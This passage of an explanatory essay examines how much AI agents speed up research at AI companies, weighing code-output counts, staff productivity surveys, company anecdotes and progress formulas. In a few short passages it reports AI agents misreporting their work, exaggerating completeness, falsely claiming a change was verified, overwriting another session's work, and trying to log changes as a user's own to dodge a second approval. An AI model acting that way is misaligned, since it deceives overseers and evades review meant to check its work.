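The argument that people wouldn't waste an hour on worthless code depends on them spending their time sensibly. Kwa suspects that coding with agents is often more fun than coding used to be, so researchers may do more of it than their research needs. They also may not notice, since developers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Kwa attributes that mistake partly to inexperience with AI, which is not a problem at Anthropic.

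Kwa is less worried about how contributors are counted. Anthropic's chart shows an average across everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If sales staff have started writing a little code with AI, they lower that average, and the rise among engineers is more than eightfold. The count would exaggerate the rise if occasional contributors had stopped coding, but he thinks that is unlikely.

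His estimate would be further off if output rose much more for some contributors than for others. In the example where 90 engineers doubled their output and 10 multiplied it by 62, taking the square root of each person's increase gives an average uplift of about 2.1 instead of 2.8.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He also gives reasons it could be higher. If AI made all the other work just 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic said in April that AI had not come close to doubling the pace of its progress. That is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because the pace of progress also depends on computing power.

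Nate Rush is among the others at METR who disagree with Kwa. He accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. He argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The basic formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also takes the question of who counts as a contributor more seriously than Kwa does. They differ mainly over how far to discount the new lines, and neither has the data to settle it. Both figures are far below 8 and well above the "no effect" that some critics infer from the weaknesses of line counts.

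### Code review and Amdahl's law

When one part of a process gets faster, the parts that don't will increasingly set the pace. Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. If a part that used to take a share *s* of the time becomes *k* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

times as fast. Even if *k* is infinite, the gain is only 1/(1 − *s*). This looks like the mistaken formula for AI's share of the code, but *s* is a share of earlier working time, not of present lines. The twofold limit for an engineer who spends half the week coding comes from this formula. Kwa's estimate can be higher because he lets researchers change the mix and use more code in place of other work, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that each piece of research needs the same ingredients as before.

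Code review is the clearest example of a step that has not kept up with faster coding. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one to review. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the change takes 1.5 hours instead of 5, a 3.3-fold speedup. If AI's changes are longer and each takes 1.5 hours to review, the speedup falls to 2.5-fold.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from March, reports that code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers also reported that many pull requests were skimmed instead of read carefully. Anthropic responded by having a team of agents look for bugs in nearly every pull request, while leaving approval to people. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. In its June report, Anthropic estimates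 that automated review of every change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, so automated review can't yet take over the whole job.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company kept up mostly by having people check less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers came to cover about 84 percent of pull requests. Developers didn't later undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses undiscovered defects and code that works but will be hard to maintain.

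This makes counts of merged code harder to interpret. A line that two people read closely in 2024 counts the same as a line that one person approved without comment in 2026. Some of the rise in merged lines may therefore come from lighter checking, which the company could have adopted without AI, at some risk.

Research has similar bottlenecks outside code. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Faster coding does little to help a team that already has more results than it can interpret.

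### What would turn lines into research value

Better data could replace several of Kwa's assumptions, and Anthropic could collect most of it. The most useful data would be records of how researchers divided their time before AI and how they divide it now. The share of time they spent on coding before AI would replace the guess of one half. Cunningham points out that the shares before and after AI could also be used to calculate the elasticity, σ, provided researchers divide their time sensibly. For example, if the coding share had fallen from 50 to 17 percent, σ would be 0.5, according to the table above.

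To correct for wordiness, the company could take samples of its code from 2024 and 2026 and have an AI system delete every line it can without changing what the programs do. Comparing what remains would show how much of the eightfold rise is unnecessary code. The company could also report research and product code separately, and give the median per contributor as well as the mean, which would deal with much of Rush's objection about who is counted.

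Researchers can also estimate time directly instead of counting lines of code. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses a language model to read records of agents' work and judge how long a person would have needed for the same tasks. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of people's estimates, although the comparison covered only 34 samples. This method handles wordy code better than a line count does, but if an agent builds a tool that nobody needed and that would have taken a person eight hours, it still credits the agent with eight hours.

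Estimating what the extra code is worth is harder and requires assessing particular pieces of it. Researchers could estimate, for a random sample of changes, how many hours of their own time they would have given for each one. Some months later, they could also record whether anyone still uses the code and whether an experiment that depended on it changed a decision. A short script that leads a team to cancel a useless training run may be worth more than everything else its author merged that month, but it isn't counted if she deleted it after using it.

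## Staff estimates of their own productivity

Researchers' own judgment is often a better guide than a line count to whether code was worth having, so AI companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers estimated that their output with Claude Mythos Preview was about four times what it would be without AI. But people can mean very different things by "four times as productive".

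### Four meanings of uplift

Ryan Greenblatt separates four of them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

- *Serial labor acceleration*, which Kwa estimated: how many times faster everyone would have to work to do as well without AI.
- *Parallel labor acceleration*: how many times as many people the company would need to do as well without AI, if the newcomers had the same mix of skills and knowledge as the current staff.
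- *Current work acceleration*: how many times as long the company's latest week of work would have taken without AI.
- *Fraction of work done by AI*: a share-of-code figure is one version of this.

Suppose a team of ten spends a week on experiments and has AI build several tools for viewing the results. The same work would have taken four weeks by hand, so the current work acceleration is 4. But without AI, the team would have skipped most of the tools and hardly missed them. It would do equally well without AI if everyone worked 1.6 times as fast, so the serial labor acceleration is 1.6. To get the same benefit by hiring, the team might need 20 people instead of 16, because extra people have to coordinate and can't run an experiment and its follow-up at the same time if the follow-up depends on the first result. The parallel labor acceleration would then be 2. In the same week, AI may have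 written 90 percent of the team's code.

A member of this team could sincerely answer 1.6, 2 or 4. Greenblatt considers measures like serial labor acceleration among the most useful for judging how close a company is to fully automating its research. The question about current work is probably the easiest to answer, because people can look at what they just did and imagine doing it without AI.

### Anthropic's surveys

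In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work and being 50 percent more productive. The options in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* included "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". With that wording, someone who finishes more tasks could report a gain regardless of the tasks' value.

Anthropic also found that 27 percent of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have happened. If this share and the 60 percent of work done with Claude both apply to output, about 16 percent of all output was new in this sense (0.60 × 0.27). An employee who used to produce 100 units and now produces 150 would now produce about 126 units of the old kind and 24 of the new. The gain would be 50 percent if the new work was worth as much as the old, but 26 percent if it was worth nothing.

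In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card gives their estimates as productivity increases of 30 to 700 percent (1.3 to 8 times), with a median of 100 percent (2 times) and a mean of 152 percent (about 2.5 times). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on this survey when it judged that the model could not automate research.

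The figure of four comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic reports that the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI models, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic first published the result in April as a geometric mean "on the order of 4×", with a wide spread of answers. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does. For instance, answers of 1, 4 and 16 have a geometric mean of 4 and an ordinary average of 7. Comparing the geometric mean of about 4 with the mean of 2.5 for Opus 4.6 would therefore be misleading. The medians of 2 and 4 are easier to compare, though they come from different groups of people.

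The timing of the poll may have raised the estimates. Anthropic had given its staff the first version of Mythos Preview on February 24, so nobody had used it for more than about five weeks. People trying a new model may think first of the tasks it has sped up most, and only later notice which other tasks have become bottlenecks. Individual answers also don't measure the whole organization's gain, since faster engineers may still have to wait for the same few reviewers.

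Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than the poll result. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company bases this on METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds the overall result plausible, and says a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work multiple times faster than they could without AI.

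### Greenblatt's objection

In the April system card, Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that it was consistent with its own experience of the model. Greenblatt responded that he thinks a serial labor acceleration of 4 is very unlikely. His best guess is about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, though he warns that it is neither confident nor precise. He also believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

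If the true value were 4, he would cut his median forecast for the milestone he calls Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3, mostly because it would mean AI was already more capable than he had thought. He therefore objected to Anthropic publishing such a number without explaining what it meant. In Redwood Research's essay, he asked Anthropic to disclose the survey question, how long people spent answering it, and its own estimate under a precise definition. Alternatively, he wrote, the company could say that it had put little effort into the survey or didn't think it meant much.

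Anthropic published more about the survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Greenblatt welcomed. Its June report then gave the number of respondents and specified that the estimates covered only projects they would have worked on regardless. This answers part of his objection by excluding projects that exist only because AI reduced the effort they take. But "output" could still mean experiments, code or findings, and people can use AI for tasks within a project that they would never have done by hand. Anthropic also doesn't quantify "somewhat lower" in the text of the report, so it could mean anything from just under 4 down to about 2.

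Other estimates lie between Greenblatt's and the poll's. Kwa (2026) estimated about 2.5 from the rise in Anthropic's code output, and Nate Rush, who discounted the same data more heavily, got about 1.6. Kwa's estimate was for the second quarter of 2026, but the date explains little of the difference between his figure and the poll's. In the first quarter, when the poll took place, code output per person was 5.8 times the old level, and his basic formula gives an uplift of about 2.4 (the square root of 5.8) before any discounts. Even after discounting the poll result for self-reporting, Kwa takes it as a sign that AI also helps with work other than code, which his estimate leaves out.

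### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Even people who estimate time savings perfectly can give a number far above the value they gain. METR explains why by comparing the tasks a person would do on a typical day before AI (old tasks) with those the same person chooses once AI is available (new tasks). It defines three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks = time to do the old tasks by hand / time to do them with AI.
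- Uplift on new tasks = time to do the new tasks by hand / time to do them with AI.
- Uplift in value = value of what the person produces with AI / value of what the person produced before.

Under some assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and used to run four experiments in that time. With AI, each experiment takes her 8 hours instead of 10. She uses the 8 hours she saves to have an agent build an interactive dashboard for her results, which would have taken her three weeks by hand.

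| | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Number done before AI | Number done with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Dashboard | 120 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Her four old experiments used to take 40 hours and now take 32, so her uplift on old tasks is 1.25. This week's work took 40 hours and would have taken 160 without AI, so her uplift on new tasks is 4. If a colleague asks how long the week's work would have taken without AI, she can correctly say four times as long.

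She spent 8 hours building the dashboard when she could have run a fifth experiment, so it must be worth at least one experiment to her. Before AI, building it would have taken as long as twelve experiments, and she never built it, so it is worth at most twelve. If all experiments are worth the same, her week is now worth between 5 and 16 experiments, compared with 4 before. Her uplift in value is therefore between 1.25 and 4, which are also the two uplifts in time. If she thinks the dashboard is worth two experiments, her uplift in value is 1.5.

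The general argument works the same way. Suppose the uplift is *O* on old tasks and *N* on new tasks, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. With AI, a person has time to do *O* times as much of the old mix, so the new mix she chooses instead must be worth at least *O* times as much as the old one. Before AI, she had time for 1/*N* of the new mix but preferred the old one, so the new mix is worth at most *N* times as much. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the full proof, which comes from the economics of price indices. Economists use the same reasoning to estimate how a price change affects people who change what they buy in response.

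The gap between the measures grows as AI gets better at particular tasks. METR gives the example of an engineer who spends half the day on documents and half on pull requests. AI speeds up only the pull requests. The value of the day's work is the square root of the number of documents and the number of pull requests multiplied together. This is the Cobb–Douglas formula Kwa used, with an exponent of one half. METR works out the first two cases below, and the third follows from the same formulas.

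| AI makes pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 times as fast | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 20 times as fast | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.50 |

The choice of survey question made little difference when AI saved people modest amounts of time. Now that AI can do some jobs twenty times as fast, an engineer with an uplift in value of about 4.5 could report more than 10.

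Cunningham's Cadillacs, the tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy, can widen the gap between estimated and actual productivity gains without limit. *Formal Uplift*, by Cunningham and Whitfill, gives the example of one of them, who began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one go. Earlier tools had made such apps easier to build, but not easy enough for him to bother. Work that would have taken him months now takes minutes, and the two concede that this can feel like a huge increase in productivity. They argue that the gain is modest, because he built almost no apps before, which is evidence that they weren't worth much to him. They suggest that such tasks partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity grows slowly.

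The inequality depends on people choosing their tasks to produce the most value and knowing how long each would take. If the researcher in the example built her dashboard for fun and never opened it again, her week would still be worth only four experiments, so her uplift in value would be 1, less than her uplift on old tasks. METR also notes other complications, such as people using AI on a task mainly to learn how to use it, which delays some of the benefit. It warns that the order of the measures could reverse in practice.

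Keeping to a fixed list of jobs or projects doesn't fully remove the problem. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17 percent. They started from the tasks that occupations involved before AI, which should make the estimate cautious, but they took their fivefold time saving from tasks people ask Claude to do. A translator may give Claude the passages it handles well, plus some that nobody would have paid to have translated, and do the rest of the job no faster. Anthropic's poll has the same weakness if researchers used AI for extra analyses and tools within their regular projects.

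### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey from February to April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. One question concerned speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three concerned value, which METR defined as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

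- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The question about months resembles serial labor acceleration for one person, and the question about copies resembles parallel labor acceleration.

The median answer for speed was 3, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. Respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, and expected this to reach 2.5 in March 2027. Speed exceeded value, as the inequality predicts, but by less than METR had expected. In METR's example, an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand gets a speed-up of 3.9 from that alone (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30).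 Some respondents may have answered the value questions by thinking about speed, which METR believes is common.

The answers are also not fully consistent with each other. Someone who would have produced half the value without AI should need about twice as long to produce all of it, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between answers to the two questions. METR also expected higher answers for copies than for months, because extra people have to coordinate, but the answers did not clearly show this. This makes it doubtful that respondents distinguished between Greenblatt's meanings, even when METR described them in plain words.

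METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional networks rather than at random, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed responded. People with strong views on AI, or unusual experience of it, may have been more willing to take part. METR paid about 70 percent of the participants an average of $200 each. Half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. The medians are therefore a poor guide to technical workers in general. They may also be a poor guide to staff at frontier AI companies, since more than a third of the sample were academics or PhD students.

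METR removed ten other responses whose answers were too inconsistent to use. Most of its results hardly depend on how strict this filter is, but the median for speed can shift. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. They know about METR's earlier trial, in which developers overestimated their gains, and METR weakly favors the explanation that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. Other possible explanations are that they overcorrected or that AI helps less with their work.

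METR examined in detail the answers of the seven people who gave 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. It could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains, at least as far as outsiders can see. What two others wrote did not match METR's sense of what agents can do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

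As another check, METR asked respondents how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29 percent of salary, which seems roughly consistent with a large productivity gain, though METR treats the result as weak evidence. An employee whose work becomes twice as valuable doesn't earn twice as much, so the pay employees would give up may be a poor measure of the tools' value to their employer.

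### Estimating effort from finished code

Analysts can estimate productivity from records of the work instead of relying on people's impressions. METR had a language model estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken by hand. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time staff actually spent, depending on the person. METR's researcher regards this as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

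Epoch AI adapted the method to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. It focused on 41 core contributors and asked three language models how long an experienced engineer, working alone without AI, would need to reproduce each merged pull request. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates, divided the hours evenly among the days the contributor had worked on the change, and added up each person's daily hours.

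| Quarter | Person-days with at least 12 hours of unaided work | Person-days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By spring 2026, core contributors produced, on about one day in twelve, more code than a skilled engineer could write by hand in 24 hours. The first quarter contains only 101 person-days, so its higher figures are less reliable. Epoch AI infers working days from the dates in the code's history, so someone who worked on a change for a week but saved it only once would appear to have done it all in a day, with or without AI. This effect can't easily explain why such days became about eight times as common between late 2025 and spring 2026, unless engineers changed how often they saved their work.

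Epoch AI calls the estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or found a simpler way to do the job. In METR's terms, Epoch AI is measuring uplift on new tasks, so the inequality applies. The models' estimates of the hours also varied. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest.

The results don't give an average speed-up either. On 75% of days in the latest quarter, contributors produced work that would have taken them less than 12 hours unaided, but they may have finished it in an hour and spent the rest of the day on something else. The study does provide fairly strong evidence that very productive coding days have become more common on this project.

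### What surveys are good for, and how to improve them

Surveys cost less than experiments, and companies can run them before releasing a model. Greenblatt criticized Anthropic's poll, but he considers a careful survey of employees, managers and leaders one of the best ways to estimate uplift from models that outsiders can't use. People can also describe things that logs don't record, such as which tasks they stopped doing or where an agent wasted their time. METR recommends surveys as a complement to tests, trials and usage data, each of which has different weaknesses.

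METR mainly recommends that AI companies define the central question carefully and ask about value instead of speed. Even a good answer would describe a person's contribution, which is only a proxy for the effect on AI progress. METR also suggests asking managers, or people who study productivity, how much more valuable employees' work has become. Managers who decide whether to pay for AI tools have more reason to look at results than at how fast the work felt, though they may not know which results depended on AI.

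Greenblatt would rather survey employees who clearly understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting than an unbiased sample of the staff. Such a group might have stronger opinions about AI than their colleagues, but METR's results suggest that many people can't answer the question precisely without some preparation. He would also prefer that a third party run the surveys, in a standard form across companies.

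METR would shorten its questionnaire, since many participants complained of fatigue, and would like to survey the same people again later. Researchers could then compare each person's prediction for March 2027 with what they report then. METR also proposes a stricter test of how much AI is worth to people. Researchers would ask respondents, or preferably their employers, how much money they would accept to give up AI tools for a month, and then take the tools away from some of them.

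## Stories of single achievements inside AI companies

AI companies also publish accounts of particular things AI did for them, which are easier to remember and repeat than survey results. Each account is mainly evidence of what AI can do. Readers tend to take it as evidence of AI's effect too, because it often includes an estimate of the time saved. How well it supports a conclusion about effect depends on who had the idea, what people did, where the time estimate came from, whether anyone would have done the work without AI, and how the company chose the case.

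### Eight hundred fixes

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic, which cut one class of API errors (failures when one program calls another) by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic wrote in its June report that the engineer who oversaw the work estimated it would have taken a person four years.

At 1,800 working hours a year, four years for 800 fixes is nine hours each. That is believable for someone who has to understand a colleague's code before changing it. But the estimate assumes that the last fix would take as long as the first, and that a person would have made all of them. If 40 of the bugs caused 95 percent of the errors, an engineer could have fixed those in nine weeks and left the rest. Errors would have fallen twentyfold instead of a thousandfold, which might have been enough.

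Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. If so, the company would not have spent four years of labor on them, and they were probably worth less to it than that labor. Their value depends on how common the errors were before the fixes. Customers would notice if failures fell from one in 100 requests to one in 100,000, but not if the rate had started at one in a million.

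Anthropic doesn't report who thought of the clean-up or how long the engineer spent on it. Reviewing 800 fixes at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, which is still a small fraction of four years.

### A crash solved in two hours

The same report describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and found that an obscure debugging flag was triggering the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

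Someone had to solve this problem, so a comparison with human time makes more sense here than for the 800 fixes. The engineer supplied the problem and Claude worked out how to solve it. But Anthropic doesn't say who made the estimate, or whether "two to three days of work" means one person's labor or the time until the crash was fixed. Several engineers would probably work on a crash of that size, and together they could do three days' labor in one afternoon.

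The story also leaves out failed attempts. Anthropic offers it as an example of its most open-ended category of tasks, in which Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If an attempt takes two hours, a person would need 20, and the person starts from scratch whenever Claude fails, the expected time is 2 + 0.24 × 20 = 6.8 hours. That is about three times as fast as working without AI, whereas someone who knew only about the successful case would expect ten times. At the earlier success rate of 26 percent, the work would have been about 1.2 times as fast. The true gains are probably higher, because Anthropic counts a session as successful only if it needed no corrections, and a small correction takes much less than 20 hours.

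Anthropic has since built a test of the same skill, called CoBench. A model receives the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood on a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored below that. CoBench includes problems the model fails to solve, and companies have less reason to tell stories about those.

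### Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer and is meant for people who don't program. Boris Cherny, who had already said that AI wrote all of his own code, posted that Claude Code had built "all" of Cowork, according to Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* reports his claim as "pretty much" all of the code. Fortune (2026) wrote that his team built it "largely" with Claude Code.

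The idea for Cowork came from people. Customers had been using Claude Code to book theater tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants, and Cherny told Fortune that a version for non-programmers was the obvious next step. Felix Rieseberg, who worked on Cowork, told Axios that the team described what it needed, let Claude write the code and guided it along the way. The team spent more time making product and architecture decisions than writing code.

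Rieseberg said the work took a week and a half, but The Decoder reports that the team had already explored ideas and built prototypes, and that Claude Code provided an extensive foundation. VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* reports that Cowork and Claude Code share the same underlying architecture. The result was a preview for Mac users on one of Anthropic's subscription plans, and it could work in only one folder at a time.

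None of these accounts includes an estimate of how long the team would have taken without AI. If Cowork was the obvious next step, Anthropic would probably have built it anyway, so AI only brought the launch forward by an unknown amount.

VentureBeat also described the project as a recursive loop in which AI builds better AI tools. But Cowork is a friendlier interface for an existing agent. It doesn't make the underlying model more capable or speed up the training of the next one, so the story is evidence about product development more than about AI research. The story also promotes both Cowork and the tool that wrote its code. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat model releases and their documentation as advertising, though it accepts that much of their content may be true.

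### Following up the early claims about Mythos Preview

In the first weeks that Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, several claims circulated inside the company that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and reported in its April system card that the contributions appeared to be real, but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood".

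In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified, and people mistook this for the model's own discovery. In others, Anthropic found it less clear who deserved credit after looking at the full timeline.

The system card doesn't describe the individual cases, but a hypothetical example shows how such a mistake could arise. In January, a researcher writes in a planning document that a certain layer may be making training unstable, and that someone should try smaller training steps there. In March, a colleague who has never seen the document asks an agent to find out why a run is unstable. The agent finds the document, tries the smaller steps, runs twenty comparisons and reports that the change solves the problem. The colleague then tells everyone that the model discovered the fix. The idea came from the researcher, although the agent did useful work by testing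 it, since it might otherwise have gone untested for a year.

In this example, the researcher's idea and the agent's comparisons were both necessary, so one could credit the researcher and the agent with 100 percent of the result each. A more useful measure of AI's impact is how much later the company would have had the result without AI. If the researcher was going to test the idea the following week, AI saved a week.

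Anthropic's later system cards describe behavior that could make attribution even harder. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 often exaggerates how complete its work is, so a claim based on an agent's own summary may be inflated. Records can also give AI too little credit. In a case Anthropic published in June, Claude tried to record its code changes as a user's own, because an agent's changes needed two approvals and a person's needed only one. A permission check stopped it.

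Anthropic warns that its follow-up has some selection bias because it focused on positive claims. For example, suppose AI makes ten contributions, each worth 5 points, and staff hastily rate three at 8, four at 5 and three at 2. The ratings add up to 50, which is the correct total. If the company rechecks only the three rated at 8, it will find that all of them were overrated but miss the three that were underrated.

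The follow-up is therefore good evidence that early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview were too strong, but weak evidence about how much the model contributed in total. Anthropic also had a reason to find smaller contributions, since it was arguing that the model had not crossed a risk threshold in its safety policy, though it had a commercial reason to find larger ones because it sells models. Outsiders can't recheck the claims without knowing what they were.

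It is easier to tell whether an idea came from the model when testers control what the model knows. The April card also describes an outside test in which an early version of Mythos Preview worked on a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. It found four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with those four, implement them and test them. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, though it was also short of time. The problem suited AI unusually well because it gave fast, clear feedback. Still, the result makes it plausible that the model had some research ideas of its own in its work at Anthropic too.

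The same questions apply to newer stories. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it announced that a model trained by Mythos 5 "with only high-level human input" had outperformed a model 100 times larger that had recently been published in *Science*. "High-level human input" could mean an instruction to beat the published model, or a few sentences that contain the main idea. Anthropic said it intended to publish the results in the coming months.

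### The best of several hundred sessions

Anthropic's June report doesn't explain how the company chose the 800 fixes or the training crash. If a company picks its best case, the story says very little about the average. Suppose that staff run 400 sessions with AI, and the best one saves 20 hours. The company could publish the same story in all of these situations:

| The other 399 sessions | Average over all 400 |
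|---|---|
| Each saves 2 hours | About 2 hours saved |
| None saves any time | 3 minutes saved |
| Each loses 15 minutes | 12 minutes lost |

Impressive stories also become more common as people use AI more, even if the AI doesn't improve. If one session in 200 goes well enough to make a good story, a team that runs 20 sessions has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one. A team that runs 400 has a chance of about 86 percent, and a company that runs 4,000 can expect about 20 stories.

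Mythos Preview itself produced a small example of selection. After it finished optimizing a piece of code, it reran the identical code about 160 more times. Its notes gave the typical running time as about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a lucky, though accurately measured, time of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". Anthropic describes this as roughly two standard deviations from the typical time. If the timings followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce a result at least that fast three or four times in 160 runs.

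A company can avoid this problem by choosing ordinary cases. For its June system card, Anthropic had an AI grader score internal sessions for the value of the work and selected examples near the median, which give a better idea of a normal day than the training crash does. In one, an engineer asked Claude to translate a set of safety-test prompts into six languages. Claude worked out why an access key had failed, ran the translation and prepared the code change. It also overwrote work from a parallel Claude session, and said that a run had verified the change although it had edited the code after that run.

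Stories of failure need the same care. The June card also describes five mistakes, which Anthropic chose partly for their severity from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In one, Claude was monitoring a software release and reported that it was healthy after checking for only one kind of error. When the problem emerged, Claude undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. A critic could cite this case as proof that AI can't handle live incidents, much as an enthusiast could cite the training crash as proof that it can. But Anthropic also reports how common each type of mistake was. Claude stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of the 886 uses, or about 5 percent.

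### What stories can establish

A single well-documented case can refute the claim that AI can't do something. The training crash case, for example, is good evidence against the view that agents need a person to spell out every step.

Stories are also available earlier than statistics. When Anthropic published its April system card, its staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks, and nobody had yet observed what it would contribute to later models. The early claims were exaggerated, but they gave Anthropic specific cases to investigate.

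Some effects hardly appear in counts. The fix for the training crash may have been one changed setting, which would add almost nothing to a count of merged lines. One Anthropic employee wrote that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping a colleague get a script running. Claude is faster, but the employee sees each request to it as a lost chance for people to work together.

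In research, an average can also be misleading if a few results matter far more than the rest. If one session in 400 leads to a finding worth 2,000 hours of work and the others produce nothing, the average value is five hours per session, but the median is zero. In its June report, Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental and that field-changing ideas arrive years apart. If so, ordinary sessions would account for most of AI's contribution in a typical year. All three of the company's stories concern engineering, which fits its statement in the June system card that the speed-up was concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment.

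If an AI system makes a major discovery in AI research, a detailed history of that case will be better evidence than an average over thousands of sessions. But to estimate AI's total contribution, a company would also have to recheck a random sample of the contributions its staff first thought were minor.

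## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

A company could know exactly how much AI speeds up its researchers and still not know how much faster AI is advancing. Researchers also need computing power, because they can test many ideas about training only by training a model. If a team produces ideas three times as fast but has the same number of chips, it has to test a smaller share of its ideas or run smaller tests. Some AI progress also has little to do with research. A company that trains its next model with ten times as much computing power will usually get a better model even if it keeps last year's methods.

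A *progress multiplier* is how many times faster progress goes because of AI assistance. It can describe AI research alone or AI capability as a whole. The multiplier for capability is normally smaller, because making researchers faster doesn't make training runs larger.

### Greenblatt's formula

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research starts from a simple case. If everyone at a company worked *X* times as fast and had *X* times as much computing for experiments, AI research would go *X* times as fast. He then guesses how much each input contributes:

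research speed = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

This is another Cobb–Douglas formula, with labor and computing power in place of code and other work. All the quantities are multiples of what they would be without AI, so compute equals 1 if AI only makes people faster. Greenblatt also thinks that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the research, then

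AI progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3.

In Kwa's basic model, Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code corresponds to a researcher uplift of 2.83. Research speed would then be 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, and AI progress would be 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5 times as fast as without AI. Greenblatt's estimate of the uplift, 1.55, gives 1.27 for research speed and 1.18 for AI progress.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents but finds either 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. The exponent for compute is 1 minus the labor exponent. Each cell in the table below gives research speed, followed by AI progress.

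| Researcher uplift | Labor exponent 0.3 | Labor exponent 0.55 | Labor exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
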